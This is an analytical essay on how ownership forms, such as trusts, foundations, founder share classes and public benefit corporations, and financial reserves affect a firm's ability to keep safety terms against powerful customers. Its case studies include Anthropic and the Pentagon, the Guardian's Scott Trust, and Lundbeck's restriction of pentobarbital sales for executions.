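# Which ownership and financing structures let firms hold safety commitments against powerful customers

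## Ownership forms and how a large customer presses a supplier

A safety term is a clause in a contract or usage policy that forbids a customer certain uses of a product for safety or ethical reasons. A drug maker might forbid the use of an anaesthetic in executions, and an AI company might forbid the use of its model to pick military targets without human control. Customers who dislike a safety term usually accept it or buy elsewhere, but a very large customer can also threaten to leave unless the supplier removes it. Someone in the firm must then decide whether to comply. The AI company Anthropic faced that choice in February 2026. According to its chief executive, Dario Amodei, the US Department of War (the Pentagon) would contract only with AI companies that accepted "any lawful use" (Amodei 2026, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*). That term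 lets the customer use the product for anything the law allows, and it overrides the supplier's own limits.

Whether a supplier refuses such demands or gives way depends partly on the convictions of the people in charge. It also depends on who owns the firm and how much money it has behind it, both of which founders and investors can arrange in advance.

### Who decides and who loses

When a large customer presses a supplier to change a safety commitment, the supplier's decision depends partly on who may change the commitment, who can remove that person, who bears the loss if the customer leaves, and how long the firm can sustain that loss.

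Delaware law governs many large American firms. Under the Delaware Code's *Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers*, a company's board of directors manages the business or directs those who do. An executive usually negotiates the contract, and the board may hear about a safety term only when a lot of money depends on it. But the board can take over the decision, and it can usually replace the chief executive. The board in turn answers to the people with the control votes, meaning the voting rights that elect and remove directors. By default, the holders of a majority of the shares can remove any director, with or without cause. If the company staggers its directors' terms over several years, shareholders need cause, unless the certificate of incorporation (the company's founding document) provides otherwise.

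When a large customer leaves, the loss falls mainly on whoever receives the firm's profits. *Ownership and Organizational Form* (Hansmann, 2006) defines a firm's owners as the people who have both the right to control it and the right to take its net earnings. Most firms give both rights to the same people, because, Hansmann argues, people who control a firm without a claim to its earnings have little incentive to maximize them. That weak incentive might help a firm keep a safety term that a customer opposes. A trustee who holds control votes but no stock loses nothing personally when a customer worth a tenth of revenue leaves. But the trustee also loses nothing personally by refusing a customer's demand unwisely. The trustee still has reasons to keep the customer, since employees may lose their jobs and the cause that the profits support will get less money.

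### The forms of ownership

| Form | Who elects the directors | Who receives the profits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary listed company | Shareholders, usually one vote per share | The same shareholders |
| Founder-controlled company with several share classes | Mainly the founder, whose shares carry extra votes | All shareholders |
| Trust ownership | Trustees bound to a stated purpose | The trust's beneficiaries and any outside shareholders; only the shareholders, if the trustees hold votes alone |
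| Foundation ownership | The board of a foundation that has no owners and must follow its charter | The foundation, which reinvests the money or gives it away, and any outside shareholders |
| Benefit corporation | Whoever holds the control votes (the form does not change this) | Shareholders |

Directors of an ordinary listed company have more freedom to turn down money than people often assume. *Benefit Corporation vs. B Corp* (2023), a guide from B Lab, a nonprofit that certifies companies, says traditional corporate law gives directors one duty, to maximize shareholder value, but Delaware's courts give them a good deal more room. In 2022 Disney publicly opposed a Florida law on classroom teaching about sexual orientation and gender identity, and the state's legislature voted to dissolve the special tax district around Walt Disney World. A shareholder then demanded company records, suspecting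 that the directors had put their own politics ahead of the value of the stock. In *Kenneth T. Simeone v. The Walt Disney Company*, the judge, Will (2023), ruled for Disney and wrote that directors have "significant discretion to guide corporate strategy", including on social and political issues. The shareholder failed to show even a credible basis to suspect wrongdoing, which Delaware judges regard as their lowest standard of proof (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2023).

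Florida was not Disney's customer, and the case concerned public speech, so it is only an analogy. But if a board may legally provoke a state government over a school law, it may probably also give up one customer over a safety term. The ordinary company's weak point is that shareholders can replace a board whose refusal they dislike.

A founder can close off that route by keeping a class of stock with extra votes. The Delaware Code allows this because it lets a company's certificate of incorporation set the powers of each class. If a company has 100 shares and the founder holds 10 of them with ten votes each, the founder has 100 of the 190 votes, a majority, but only a tenth of the profits. Outside shareholders then cannot remove the founder for refusing a customer. They also cannot stop the founder from dropping the safety term, so the commitment lasts only as long as the founder supports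 it.

Trust ownership replaces an individual owner with trustees who must serve a stated purpose. *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2018) reports that the Milton Hershey School Trust has owned a majority of the voting shares of the Hershey chocolate company for nearly a century, and that charitable trusts control the Tata group in India. Trustees can also hold votes without a matching claim on profits. Delaware lets a company give one class of stock the right to elect particular directors, and only the holders of that class can then remove those directors without cause.

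Foundation ownership is common in northern Europe and rare in the United States, where a 1969 tax law bars private foundations from owning more than 20% of the voting shares of a business (Hershey's trust is an exception). A founder typically gives the controlling shares to a foundation late in life, and in Denmark the gift is irrevocable. The founder chooses the first board. Board members receive fixed pay and generally elect their own successors. Danish regulators can make a foundation follow its charter and the law, but they cannot intervene in business decisions. Hansmann and Thomsen add that private parties generally lack standing to sue over mismanagement.

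Few commercial boards have more protection from removal than that. How the board uses that protection depends on the charter. Hansmann and Thomsen quote the Hempel Foundation's charter as typical. It puts the continuation and development of the Hempel companies first and charity, funded from the profits, second. A board that read that literally could drop a safety term to keep the company healthy and believe it had done its duty.

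### The Delaware public benefit corporation

A benefit corporation is a company whose legal form requires directors to weigh a public benefit alongside shareholders' returns. Delaware calls it a public benefit corporation, or PBC, and has allowed the form since 2013. The law firm Weil counts nearly two dozen Delaware PBCs that trade on public markets or plan to soon. AI companies have also adopted the form.

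Under the Delaware Code's *Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations*, the company names at least one specific public benefit in its certificate of incorporation. Its directors must balance that benefit, the stockholders' financial interests, and the best interests of the people whom the company's conduct materially affects. The statute sets no weights for these three considerations. Under its safe harbor, directors satisfy their duties to the company and its stockholders if their decision is informed and disinterested and is "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

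The people a public benefit corporation (PBC) is supposed to help cannot enforce its directors' duty to balance that benefit against other interests. Directors owe them no duty on account of the benefit, and only stockholders above a threshold may sue over the balancing. At a private company, the plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the shares. At a listed company, they need 2% or $2 million of shares, whichever is less. The threshold is therefore $20 million of stock for a private PBC worth $1 billion, but only $2 million, or 0.004% of the shares, for a listed one worth $50 billion. Listing lets many more investors sue, but they may well want the company to win the customer back.

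No Delaware court had ruled directly on these duties before July 29, 2026. Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco describe the case in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*. A private PBC needed capital and took it from two existing investors, on terms that would raise their stake from about 25% to nearly 85%, and other stockholders sued. When directors of an ordinary Delaware company sell control, they must seek the best value reasonably available for stockholders. The court held that directors of a PBC must balance the three interests even in such a sale, applied the safe harbor and dismissed the claims. A PBC board therefore faces little legal risk if it gives up a large customer over a safety term, or if it meets, considers the matter carefully and gives in.

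Reporting adds only modest pressure. A Delaware PBC must send its stockholders a statement on its public benefit every two years but need not publish it. Some other states follow a stricter model law. According to B Lab, that law requires a benefit corporation to report every year to the public as well as its stockholders, and to measure itself against a third-party standard.

A certified B Corp is a company that holds a private certificate of social performance from B Lab. A benefit corporation, by contrast, has a legal structure and need not meet B Lab's standards, according to B Lab's *What's the difference between a Certified B Corp and a benefit corporation?*. Becoming a benefit corporation is one way to meet the certificate's legal requirement. The certificate used to require a score of at least 80 points, but B Lab has replaced the scoring with minimum requirements in seven areas,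 which outside assurance firms check. A company that loses its certificate keeps the same directors and distribution of votes.

### The customer's means of pressure

The most direct threat a large customer can make is to leave. The threat is stronger when the supplier has built more for that customer alone and when its revenue concentration, the share of revenue that comes from its largest customer or customers, is higher. Hansmann uses "lock-in" to describe the position of someone who has made investments specific to one trading partner and is then exposed to that partner's decisions. A supplier that has hired security-cleared staff or built a special version for one buyer is in that position. The buyer may be locked in too if it has rebuilt its own systems around the product, which would make leaving expensive.

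A customer can also keep its present contract but withhold future business. This loss is easy to overlook because it does not reduce the supplier's revenue this year, but it may be the bigger threat to a young firm whose investors have paid for growth. If the customer switches to a rival, the rival gains money and a prestigious reference, and people inside the firm that refused can argue that the safety term protects nobody because the customer gets the product anyway. A customer that holds shares in the supplier can also use its votes to apply pressure.

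A customer retaliates beyond the contract when it harms a supplier outside their own dealings, for example by barring third parties from trading with it. Most private customers have limited means to do this. A government has many, because it also taxes, licenses and regulates. Disney's loss of control over its special district is one example of what a government can do. The courts offer uncertain protection. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reported in August that a federal judge in California had found "unlawful retaliation" in the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A month later, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the label, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026).

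### How long a firm can hold out

One formula covers most of these pressures. Let R be the firm's yearly revenue and s the customer's share of it. Let c be the share of all other revenue that leaves too, because the customer retaliates or because other buyers take fright. Let m be the margin, the part of each dollar of sales that remains after the costs that vanish along with the sale. The yearly loss L is then

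L = m × R × [s + c(1 − s)]

A firm whose normal yearly surplus is at least as large as L can carry on indefinitely. If L exceeds the surplus, the firm has to draw on its reserves, and

Endurance in years = reserves ÷ (L − yearly surplus)

Take a firm with revenue of 100, a margin of 0.4, a yearly surplus of 5 and reserves of 30.

| Customer's share (s) | Other revenue lost (c) | Yearly loss (L) | Endurance |
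| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0 | 4.0 | No limit |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 5.8 | About 37 years |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 14.8 | About 3 years |
| 0.4 | 0.05 | 17.2 | About 2.5 years |

Losing a customer that provides 10% of revenue does this firm little harm. But if that customer can also drive away 30% of the remaining business, the firm loses 37% of its revenue in total. Low revenue concentration is therefore reassuring only if the customer cannot drive away the supplier's other customers.

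The 37-year figure is too sensitive to small changes to serve as a forecast, because the loss in that row barely exceeds the surplus. With c at 0.06 instead of 0.05, endurance falls to about 26 years. The three-year figure is steadier, staying between about two and a half and four years for c from 0.25 to 0.35. The formula also assumes that the lost revenue goes at once and never returns, and that the firm cuts no other costs. It leaves out future business that the customer withholds. If the refusal attracts new buyers, c can be negative.

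Reserves can run out early as well. Lenders often require a borrower to keep a minimum amount of cash, and if the firm in the example must keep 20 of its 30, its reserves last one year instead of three. It can then try to raise new money, but that may mean giving up control. The Delaware case of July 2026 did not involve a safety term, but it shows how much a company's ownership can change in a single financing. Investors with 85% of the votes can elect a new board, so a firm that kept its safety term despite losing a customer might still lose the term when new investors take control. A separate class of control votes could in principle survive such a deal, but an investor offering the only available cash may ask the firm to abolish it.

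### Choosing the cases

Well-known refusals are a poor sample because companies that give up a large account on principle get press coverage and often issue a statement, but companies tell no one when they delete a clause at a customer's request. Unusual ownership also makes a refusal more newsworthy. Suppose 100 trust-owned firms and 100 ordinary companies receive the same demand, and 30 of each refuse. If journalists report 20 of the trust-owned firms' refusals and 5 of the others, trust-owned firms will account for 80% of reported refusals, even though ownership made no difference to the refusal rate. The cases therefore have to include firms that gave way despite protective ownership and ordinary companies that refused.

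Some firms also disappear from the data when they are sold. Hansmann and Thomsen found this when they compared the profits of Danish companies. Foreign buyers often acquire the most profitable of the companies not owned by foundations, and those companies then leave the stock exchange and the statistics. A firm that refused a customer, ran out of money and sold itself may be missing from the data for the same reason.

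A harder problem is that founders choose the ownership form. A founder who cares enough about a limit to refuse a large customer may also care enough to set up a trust, so the founder's commitment could explain both the trust and the refusal. Hansmann and Thomsen considered a similar explanation for the good profits of foundation-owned firms, that founders hand over only successful companies. They thought it implausible because half of the firms in their sample had been under foundations for more than five decades, and any initial advantage should have faded. That argument does not apply to young companies whose founders still run them. For these companies, more useful evidence comes from firms that changed owners while their safety terms were in force, and from suppliers with different owners that received the same demand from the same customer.

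## The Guardian, the Telegraph and the Tampa Bay Times

Most newspapers have a rule that advertisers can buy space but not coverage, which works much like a safety commitment. An advertiser who dislikes a story can ask the editor to soften it and take its money elsewhere if the editor refuses. A government can make the same request and threaten to go to court. The Guardian, the Daily Telegraph and the Tampa Bay Times have faced such pressure, or the shortage of money that makes it hard to resist, under three quite different owners.

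### The Scott Trust

C. P. Scott edited the Manchester Guardian for 57 years, and his family came to own it. When he died in 1932, the paper passed to his sons John and Edward. Edward died in a sailing accident four months later, according to Harris Manchester College's *Dynasty Guardian*. That left John as the main owner, and death duties, the inheritance tax of the time, could have forced his heirs to sell. In June 1936 he gave the Guardian and its sister paper, the Manchester Evening News, together worth more than £1 million, to a trust. His adviser Gavin Simonds, later Lord Chancellor, told him, "You are trying to divest yourself of a property right." Simonds thought the idea repugnant to English law.

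John Scott at first kept the sole right to appoint trustees, so the arrangement depended on him, much as a founder-controlled company depends on its founder. He gave up that right in 1948, when he replaced the original deed because it might have failed to avoid the tax. From then on, the trustees chose new members themselves.

In October 2008, again partly because of tax, the trustees moved their shares into a limited company, The Scott Trust Limited, and began to wind up the old trust. Ponsford (2008), in *Guardian-owning Scott Trust to fold after 72 years*, quoted their reasons, which were that a non-charitable trust has a finite lifespan, unlike a company, and that future changes to inheritance tax could in theory "threaten the Guardian's independence". The trustees became the company's directors and held all its shares. The company cannot pay dividends, and if it closes, its assets must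 go to a body with a similar purpose. The trustees also said that nobody could alter the core purpose in its constitution. Although the new owner is a limited company, this is still a case of trust ownership, and no outside investor has a vote.

According to the Scott Trust's governance framework (2025), the company's main object is to secure the "financial position and editorial independence of the Guardian in perpetuity". It also promotes press freedom and liberal journalism, but only as far as that is consistent with the main object. The clause does not rank money and independence. If an advertiser threatened to leave over a story, the two would conflict, and the directors would have to judge how much revenue the Guardian could lose before its financial position was in danger. The Hempel Foundation's charter, by comparison, puts the companies first.

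The board fills its own vacancies. Most directors serve five years and can serve five more. The editor-in-chief and one serving Guardian journalist have seats, and the board appoints the journalist after an indicative vote of the staff. Most directors received £14,000 for the year to March 2025, according to the Scott Trust's *Annual Report and Consolidated Financial Statements* (2025), and none has a share in the profits.

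The Trust's board chooses the editor, sets the editor's salary and can dismiss the editor. Guardian Media Group, the operating company that the Trust owns, sells the advertising, but its executives don't control the editor's job or pay. The Group's board cannot settle a lawsuit on its own authority if the case might compromise the independence of the paper's journalism. A commercial manager who wanted a story dropped would therefore have to persuade an editor who answers to the Trust. The weak point is that the Trust's directors could appoint a more accommodating editor, and no outside shareholder could vote them out.

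### How the endowment covers losses

The Guardian loses money in most years and draws on an endowment of shares, bonds and private equity, which is managed by another company the Trust owns. Much of the money came from the 2014 sale of a 50.1% stake in Auto Trader, a car advertising business, for £619 million.

The editor and the chief executive prepare a budget and a three-year plan. Guardian Media Group's board reviews them and passes them to the Scott Trust, which gives final approval and decides how much endowment money the Guardian receives. The endowment's board advises on how much the fund can afford to give. The Trust's accounts give the figures.

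| Year to March | Revenue | Adjusted operating loss | Cash outflow | Endowment at year end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | £257.8m | £33.9m | £36.5m | £1,274.9m |
| 2025 | £275.9m | £32.7m | £24.3m | £1,246.3m |

Ponsford (2026), in *Guardian grows revenue to record £282m boosted by US operation*, reported that the Guardian's revenue reached £282 million in the year to March 2026 and its endowment grew by £100 million to £1.35 billion. The newspaper's losses, measured as cash outflow, continued to fall.

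The endurance formula shows how much protection this is. Assume the worst about costs, that the paper saves nothing when a customer leaves, and assume the investments earn nothing. Using the 2025 figures:

| Revenue lost | Yearly cash shortfall | Years until the endowment runs out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | £24m | 51 |
| One advertiser worth 2% of revenue | £30m | 42 |
| Everything that does not come from readers (about a third) | £116m | 11 |

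The 2% advertiser is hypothetical, and 2% is probably large for a single account. A return of 2.4% a year would cover the shortfall in that row and leave the fund intact. Covering the shortfall in the last row would take more than 9% a year, which no trustee should count on, but the fund would still last eleven years, which is long enough to rebuild a business.

The directors would start cutting costs long before the fund reached zero, as they did in 2016, because they have to preserve the Guardian in perpetuity. The Trust's funds fell from £838 million in July 2015 to £740 million in January 2016, and that March the group announced 250 job cuts and a plan to break even within three years. The remaining funds were still seven times the amount lost in those six months. The table therefore shows how calmly the directors can treat the loss of one advertiser better than it predicts how long they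 would go on losing money.

The Guardian also has very low revenue concentration. Nearly two-thirds of its revenue comes from readers, and Ponsford counts 1.4 million people who pay regularly. In the United States, reader donations supply 70.7% of revenue and advertising around a quarter, according to Axios' *The Guardian posts record U.S. revenue of $81M* (2026). Readers can also put pressure on the paper, because thousands can cancel at once over a story that offends them. But a paper that publicly refuses an advertiser may attract donations.

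The endowment protects the Guardian, and the ownership helps explain why there is an endowment. If an ordinary listed company sold a stake for £619 million, many of its shareholders would want the cash. The Scott Trust cannot pay a dividend, so the money stayed in the endowment.

### The Snowden hard drives

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), leaked secret files on surveillance by the NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ. The Guardian received them through Glenn Greenwald, a reporter who lived in Brazil, and began to publish stories. Although the British government was not a customer of the paper, it had more leverage than an advertiser because it could ask a court for an injunction to stop publication in advance, which lawyers call prior restraint.

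Jeremy Heywood, the cabinet secretary and Britain's most senior civil servant, told the editor, Alan Rusbridger, to stop publishing articles based on the files. "We can do this nicely or we can go to law," he said, according to Poynter's *Watch The Guardian destroy hard drives with Snowden files* (2014). Rusbridger recalled in a column, quoted in TimesLIVE's *Snowden files destroyed* (2013), that an official said by telephone, "You've had your fun. Now we want the stuff back." The government wanted the paper to hand over or destroy the files. Rusbridger answered that he could not report on the subject if he complied.

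He also told the officials that destruction would achieve little because copies existed outside Britain. According to his later evidence to MPs, reproduced by emptywheel (2013), he informed the cabinet secretary in July that the Guardian was sharing material with the New York Times. Reason's *U.K. Intelligence Destroyed Newspaper's Hard Drives, Says The Guardian's Editor* quotes his column, which described an injunction as "explicitly and imminently on the table". An injunction could have stopped the London staff from reporting on the files at all.

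The Guardian chose to destroy its London copies. On July 20, in the basement of their offices, staff took angle grinders and drills to the hard drives and memory chips while two GCHQ officials watched and pointed out which parts of the circuit boards to destroy. The officials photographed the debris but took nothing away, according to the Guardian's account, quoted in Boing Boing's *How British spies exorcise a leak-haunted laptop* (2013). Twelve days later the paper published a story about American funding of GCHQ.

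The Guardian kept publishing because it had people and files in other countries. Most of its NSA stories already came out of New York, where the First Amendment makes prior restraint very hard to obtain, and DW's *Muzzling the press* reported that copies of the files remained in Brazil and the United States. The Scott Trust's purpose clause would not have protected the paper from a British injunction. Under one, a trust-owned paper with a single office in London and a single set of files would have had to stop or defy the court, while a commercially owned paper with a New York newsroom could have carried on as the Guardian did. The New York Times, which belongs to a listed company, also had some of the files.

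The contribution of ownership is harder to see because it mostly ruled out certain kinds of pressure. The Guardian had no proprietor with other British businesses to protect, and no outside shareholders who could replace the board over a legal fight. The only owner who could have removed Rusbridger was a board set up to protect the paper's independence. Ownership probably also helped to pay for the second jurisdiction, since a loss-making paper that opens a newsroom abroad needs an owner willing to wait for a return. Many commercial publishers have made similar investments, though.

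So the second jurisdiction allowed the Guardian to keep publishing the stories. The Trust may also have made Rusbridger more willing to publish them, but the evidence for this is much weaker. Editors at papers with other kinds of owner have also published state secrets, and we can't separate the effect of his own convictions from that of his job security.

Rusbridger also made a concession by agreeing to the destruction of the drives, as the government had asked, but the Guardian kept what it cared about, the ability to publish. The paper lost little because it had copies elsewhere, and Rusbridger called the destruction a "peculiarly pointless piece of symbolism". A firm cannot make such a trade if the only copy of its product is within reach of the state making the demand.

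### HSBC at two newspapers

HSBC put pressure as an advertiser on both the Guardian and the Telegraph, which have different owners, so comparing the two papers might isolate the effect of ownership. In February 2015 the Guardian and several other news organisations published stories from leaked files of HSBC's Swiss private bank, which showed how it had helped wealthy clients avoid or evade tax. The Guardian says HSBC paused its advertising in the paper at around that time.

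Later that month Peter Oborne, the Telegraph's chief political commentator, resigned and published his reasons on openDemocracy. He accused the paper of giving the Swiss files very little space in order to protect HSBC's advertising account. He wrote that HSBC had already withdrawn its advertising once, after Telegraph reporters investigated accounts at the bank's Jersey operation, and that managers had been anxious to win it back. The Telegraph, which then belonged to the brothers David and Frederick Barclay, called his attack unfounded. It declined to discuss individual clients and said that the separation of advertising from journalism was fundamental to its business.

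Oborne's charge is more credible because he knew the paper well and gave up a good job to make it. But he relied partly on what colleagues had told him, and the thin coverage could have had other causes. The Telegraph's denial is weak evidence against him, because the paper would have issued it whether or not he was right. His account remains an allegation without the paper's internal messages.

If he was right, the trust-owned paper resisted HSBC and the privately owned paper gave way. If ownership made no difference and every paper resisted a big advertiser half the time, that pattern would appear in a quarter of such pairs by chance. If trust-owned papers resisted 80% of the time and privately owned papers 40%, it would appear in 48% of pairs. The pattern is therefore about twice as likely if ownership matters that much, which should make a sceptic only slightly more confident that it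 does.

The two papers also differed in ways unrelated to ownership. The Guardian had taken part in the investigation and had months of its own work to publish, while the Telegraph would have been following a rival's scoop. They had different readers and politics. We can make the comparison only because Oborne spoke up, so we miss cases in which both papers gave way quietly. Studies that follow many advertisers across many newspapers can deal with some of these problems.

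Private ownership does not excuse a paper for giving in to an advertiser, since a wealthy owner can absorb the loss of a bank's advertising as easily as the Scott Trust can. But a private owner bears that loss personally and is free to decide that the story is not worth the money.

The Telegraph has since changed owners, which makes another kind of test possible. The German publisher Axel Springer lent it £7 million months before taking it over, according to *Axel Springer gave Telegraph £7m loan months before takeover* (Tobitt, 2026). A researcher could compare how the paper covers its largest advertisers before and after the takeover. That would hold the paper's history and most of its readers constant, although a new owner may also bring in new editors.

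### What the trustees sold

The Observer, a Sunday paper, belonged to the same group as the Guardian until April 2025, when the Scott Trust sold it to Tortoise Media, a young news company. The Trust went ahead with the sale even though journalists had gone on strike against it in December 2024.

It argued that the two papers faced different challenges and that the Observer needed fresh investment, particularly to build a digital business. The Scott Trust accounts also describe the safeguards in the deal. The Trust invested in Tortoise, became one of its largest shareholders and took a seat on its board. Tortoise undertook to protect the Observer's editorial independence and to honour the Trust's liberal values and journalistic standards in its editorial code. Ponsford put the Guardian group's lost print revenue at about £18 million a year. The group's editorial staff fell from 913 to 865,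 partly through redundancies and partly through transfers that came with the sale.

The trustees may have been right that a Sunday newspaper with little digital business would have a better future with an owner who concentrates on it. The journalists who objected were not doing so for the sake of profit, and neither side could settle the argument by citing the Trust's purpose, because the core purpose names only the Guardian. The Observer came under the subsidiary purpose of supporting liberal journalism in general, which the trustees could claim to serve by selling. The Observer's protection now comes from Tortoise's undertakings and a minority shareholder with one board seat, which is much weaker than sole ownership.

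The earlier sale of the Manchester Evening News is a clearer example. The paper was one of the two that John Scott put into the trust in 1936, and the original deed required the trustees to carry on both on the same principles as before. In 2010 the group sold it and 31 other regional titles to Trinity Mirror, a commercial publisher. By then the purpose clause protected only the Guardian, the paper the trustees cared about most.

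The Guardian's ownership shows why the wording of a trust's rules matters to a company with a safety term. The Scott Trust's rules require 75% of the directors to approve the sale of the Guardian or a significant part of it, and they put the editor in charge of what the paper prints. A safety term that a purpose clause does not mention has no comparable protection. Trustees could drop it to keep a large customer and argue, perhaps sincerely, that they were securing the company's future.

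### A nonprofit owner without an endowment

The Tampa Bay Times in Florida has had a nonprofit owner for almost half a century. Paul Poynter bought a majority of the paper, then the St. Petersburg Times, in 1912. His son Nelson founded a journalism school, now the Poynter Institute, and left the paper to it when he died in 1978, according to WHYY's *A nonprofit lifeline for the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette*. Nelson Poynter meant the bequest to keep ownership independent and local, and so far it has.

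He did not leave an endowment to match the Guardian's, and the paper has had to borrow. Some years before 2016 it took out a $25 million loan. In 2016, having already sold other property, it sold its eight-story headquarters for $19 million to pay off part of that debt and agreed to rent back several floors for 15 years, as WUSF's *Tampa Bay Times Sells St. Petersburg Headquarters* (2016) reported. The full sale price would cover only about three-quarters of the original loan. The sale also used up a reserve that the paper could not draw on again and left it with rent to pay.

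The Tampa Bay Times has also borrowed from local investors. The loans carry no voting rights, so the Poynter Institute still owns the paper and decides who runs it. But a lender can refuse to renew a loan, or demand repayment if the borrower breaks its terms, and either could put a paper without cash out of business. Wealthy people who invest in their own city are also likely to appear in its local newspaper, as developers, employers or political donors. That is a conflict of interest even if no lender ever mentions a story. The conflict alone does not show that any lender changed the coverage, which would require comparing how the paper wrote about the lenders before and after the loans.

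If an editor at the Guardian offends a wealthy person and the paper loses money as a result, it can rely on its endowment. An editor at the Tampa Bay Times may have to wonder whether the paper will have to ask that person's friends for its next loan, and that worry matters even if nobody makes a threat.

The Scott Trust also keeps its board separate from the one that runs the Guardian's business, so that someone other than the managers decides whether a commercial problem is serious enough to threaten the trust's purpose. At the Tampa Bay Times, by contrast, Paul Tash rose to the top of both the newspaper company and the institute that owns it, according to Poynter (2026). Someone who leads both will know the paper's finances very well but can hardly act as an outside check on its managers.

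In 2026 the Poynter Institute still owned the Times. Tash retired, and Neil Brown, who had edited the paper for seven years, took charge of the institute. In January, responding to the Block family's decision to give up on the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette, Poynter wrote, as a newspaper owner itself, that big-city papers face "at times steep climbs" in finding the audience and revenue to pay for journalism. The Blocks' decision shows that the problem is not limited to nonprofit owners. Nelson Poynter's bequest settled who would own his paper, but each generation of managers has still had to find the money to run it.

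## Drug makers that refused to supply executions

American prisons could buy execution drugs from wholesalers without the manufacturer's knowledge, so a manufacturer that objected had to find a way to refuse.

Most states with the death penalty used three injections. Sodium thiopental sedated the prisoner, a second drug caused paralysis and a third stopped the heart. Hospira, a listed company in Illinois, was the only American maker of thiopental. *Lethal Injection Then and Now* (Lain, 2026) reports that Hospira moved production to Italy in 2010 after federal inspectors found many faults at its ageing plant in North Carolina. Italian officials would license the new plant only if Hospira guaranteed that no prison would use the drug in an execution, and they threatened to hold the company liable. *U.S. company discontinues key death penalty drug* (Associated Press, 2011) reported that Hospira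 consulted its wholesalers and concluded that it could not give the guarantee. In January 2011 it discontinued the drug, which also ended the supply to hospitals.

States turned to pentobarbital, another sedative. Lundbeck, a Danish company, was the only supplier in the United States and sold it as Nembutal, mainly for severe epileptic seizures. Oklahoma had already used it in an execution in December 2010.

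### Lundbeck's change of mind

Lundbeck acquired Nembutal, a brand of pentobarbital, along with several other minor products when it bought the American company Ovation in 2009. Nembutal brought in less than 1% of Lundbeck's sales, according to Death Penalty News' *Lundbeck Won't Pull Controversial Drug* (2011), and executions accounted for a tiny part of that. States had carried out 15 executions with pentobarbital by July 2011, while Lundbeck put its sales at about 50 million doses a year. Even at a hundred doses each, those executions would have used about 0.003% of one year's sales.

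Lundbeck would have lost almost no revenue by refusing to supply prisons, yet for six months it insisted that it could not refuse. In January a spokeswoman, who had learned of the executions from reporters, said that "from a legal perspective, we can't control that" (Scientific American's *Death-Row Drug Dilemma*). American law lets licensed health workers use an approved drug as they see fit, and wholesalers sold Nembutal to any buyer with the right licences. In March campaigners asked the company to write a ban on prison sales into its distribution contracts. The chief executive, Ulf Wiinberg, replied, "We don't believe it will work and we will not do it" (Death Penalty News' *Danish company won't withdraw US execution drug*, 2011).

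Wiinberg had considered withdrawing the drug, but doctors told him that patients needed it. A survey that Lundbeck later cited supported them. Of more than 200 American doctors and pharmacists, 90% said that losing Nembutal would compromise emergency treatment for some seizures, according to PharmaTimes' *Lundbeck moves to stop use of Nembutal for executions in USA*. As long as the company saw only two options, selling to everyone or selling to no one, it could defend doing nothing as the humane choice.

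Maya Foa, an investigator at the London legal charity Reprieve, said in a May 2011 report carried by The World (2016) that Lundbeck could instead sell through specialty pharmacies, which exist to distribute products that a manufacturer wants to restrict or monitor. Lundbeck replied that it had considered this and thought it wouldn't be effective.

The pressure grew over the next few weeks. Reprieve (2011) reported that Unipension, a Danish pension fund, sold 40 million kroner of Lundbeck shares and complained that the company had failed to engage in "genuine dialogue". In a June letter in the medical journal The Lancet, five doctors writing on behalf of 58 others called for tighter distribution. A minister told the Danish parliament that Denmark's ambassador in Washington had written to nine state governors (Folketinget, 2011). Wiinberg met Foa in June and, according to Hands Off Cain's *DANES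 TRY TO BLOCK USE OF DRUG IN US EXECUTIONS* (2011), told her that Lundbeck had "reconsidered its position". On July 1 the company announced a restricted distribution system of the kind Foa had described.

Pressure alone probably doesn't explain the reversal. Reprieve had also supplied a design that answered Lundbeck's best objection, the harm to patients.

There is little evidence of what part Lundbeck's majority owner, the Lundbeck Foundation, played in these events. The foundation's chief executive, Skole, has described it as a long-term owner of healthcare businesses, and such an owner might well care about a drug company's reputation. But Wiinberg said at the time that he had felt no pressure from shareholders, according to *Danish firm Lundbeck to stop US jails using drug for lethal injections* (Gabbatt and Batty, 2011). This is weak evidence, because executives like to present decisions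 as their own and a majority owner can press the chairman privately. Reprieve's *What role can investors play?* states that the sale of shares by Unipension, a pension fund, prompted Lundbeck to act, although Reprieve was writing for investors it hoped to recruit. The timing fits, since the sale came a few weeks before the reversal, but the sale was small, at roughly 0.2% of the company (judging by the value of a stake that Norway's state fund held).

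The foundation could have forced a decision at the annual meeting in March, where shareholders barely discussed the drug's use in executions. A representative of small shareholders compared Lundbeck to a knife maker, who cannot know how people use the knives. The foundation owned the company both when Wiinberg refused to restrict the drug and when he later agreed to, so its ownership cannot explain the change. Foundation ownership may have made both decisions safer for him, because no coalition of minority shareholders could have removed him for either.

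### How the distribution controls worked

Under the old system, several distributors filled orders from anyone who held the federal and state licences for controlled substances. The new one, set out in a press release by Lundbeck (2011), worked as follows:

1. A hospital or treatment centre that wants Nembutal signs a form. It declares that the purchase is for its own use and promises not to pass the drug on without Lundbeck's written permission. By signing, it also agrees not to make the drug available for capital punishment.
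2. Lundbeck reviews every order before anything ships, and refuses orders from prisons in states that carry out executions.
3. If Lundbeck approves the order, the drug goes straight to the buyer through a single specialty pharmacy programme. This is the "drop ship" part. Ordinary wholesalers no longer hold stock that they could sell to someone else.
4. If a distributor breaks the agreement, Lundbeck takes action against it.

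The law still allowed a licensed buyer to use pentobarbital however it liked, but the signed form added a private promise. Lundbeck also reviewed orders, so it no longer had to rely on wholesalers to notice when a prison was ordering the drug. Most of Lundbeck's effort went into finding out who had the product, because a safety term in a contract does very little if the supplier doesn't know that.

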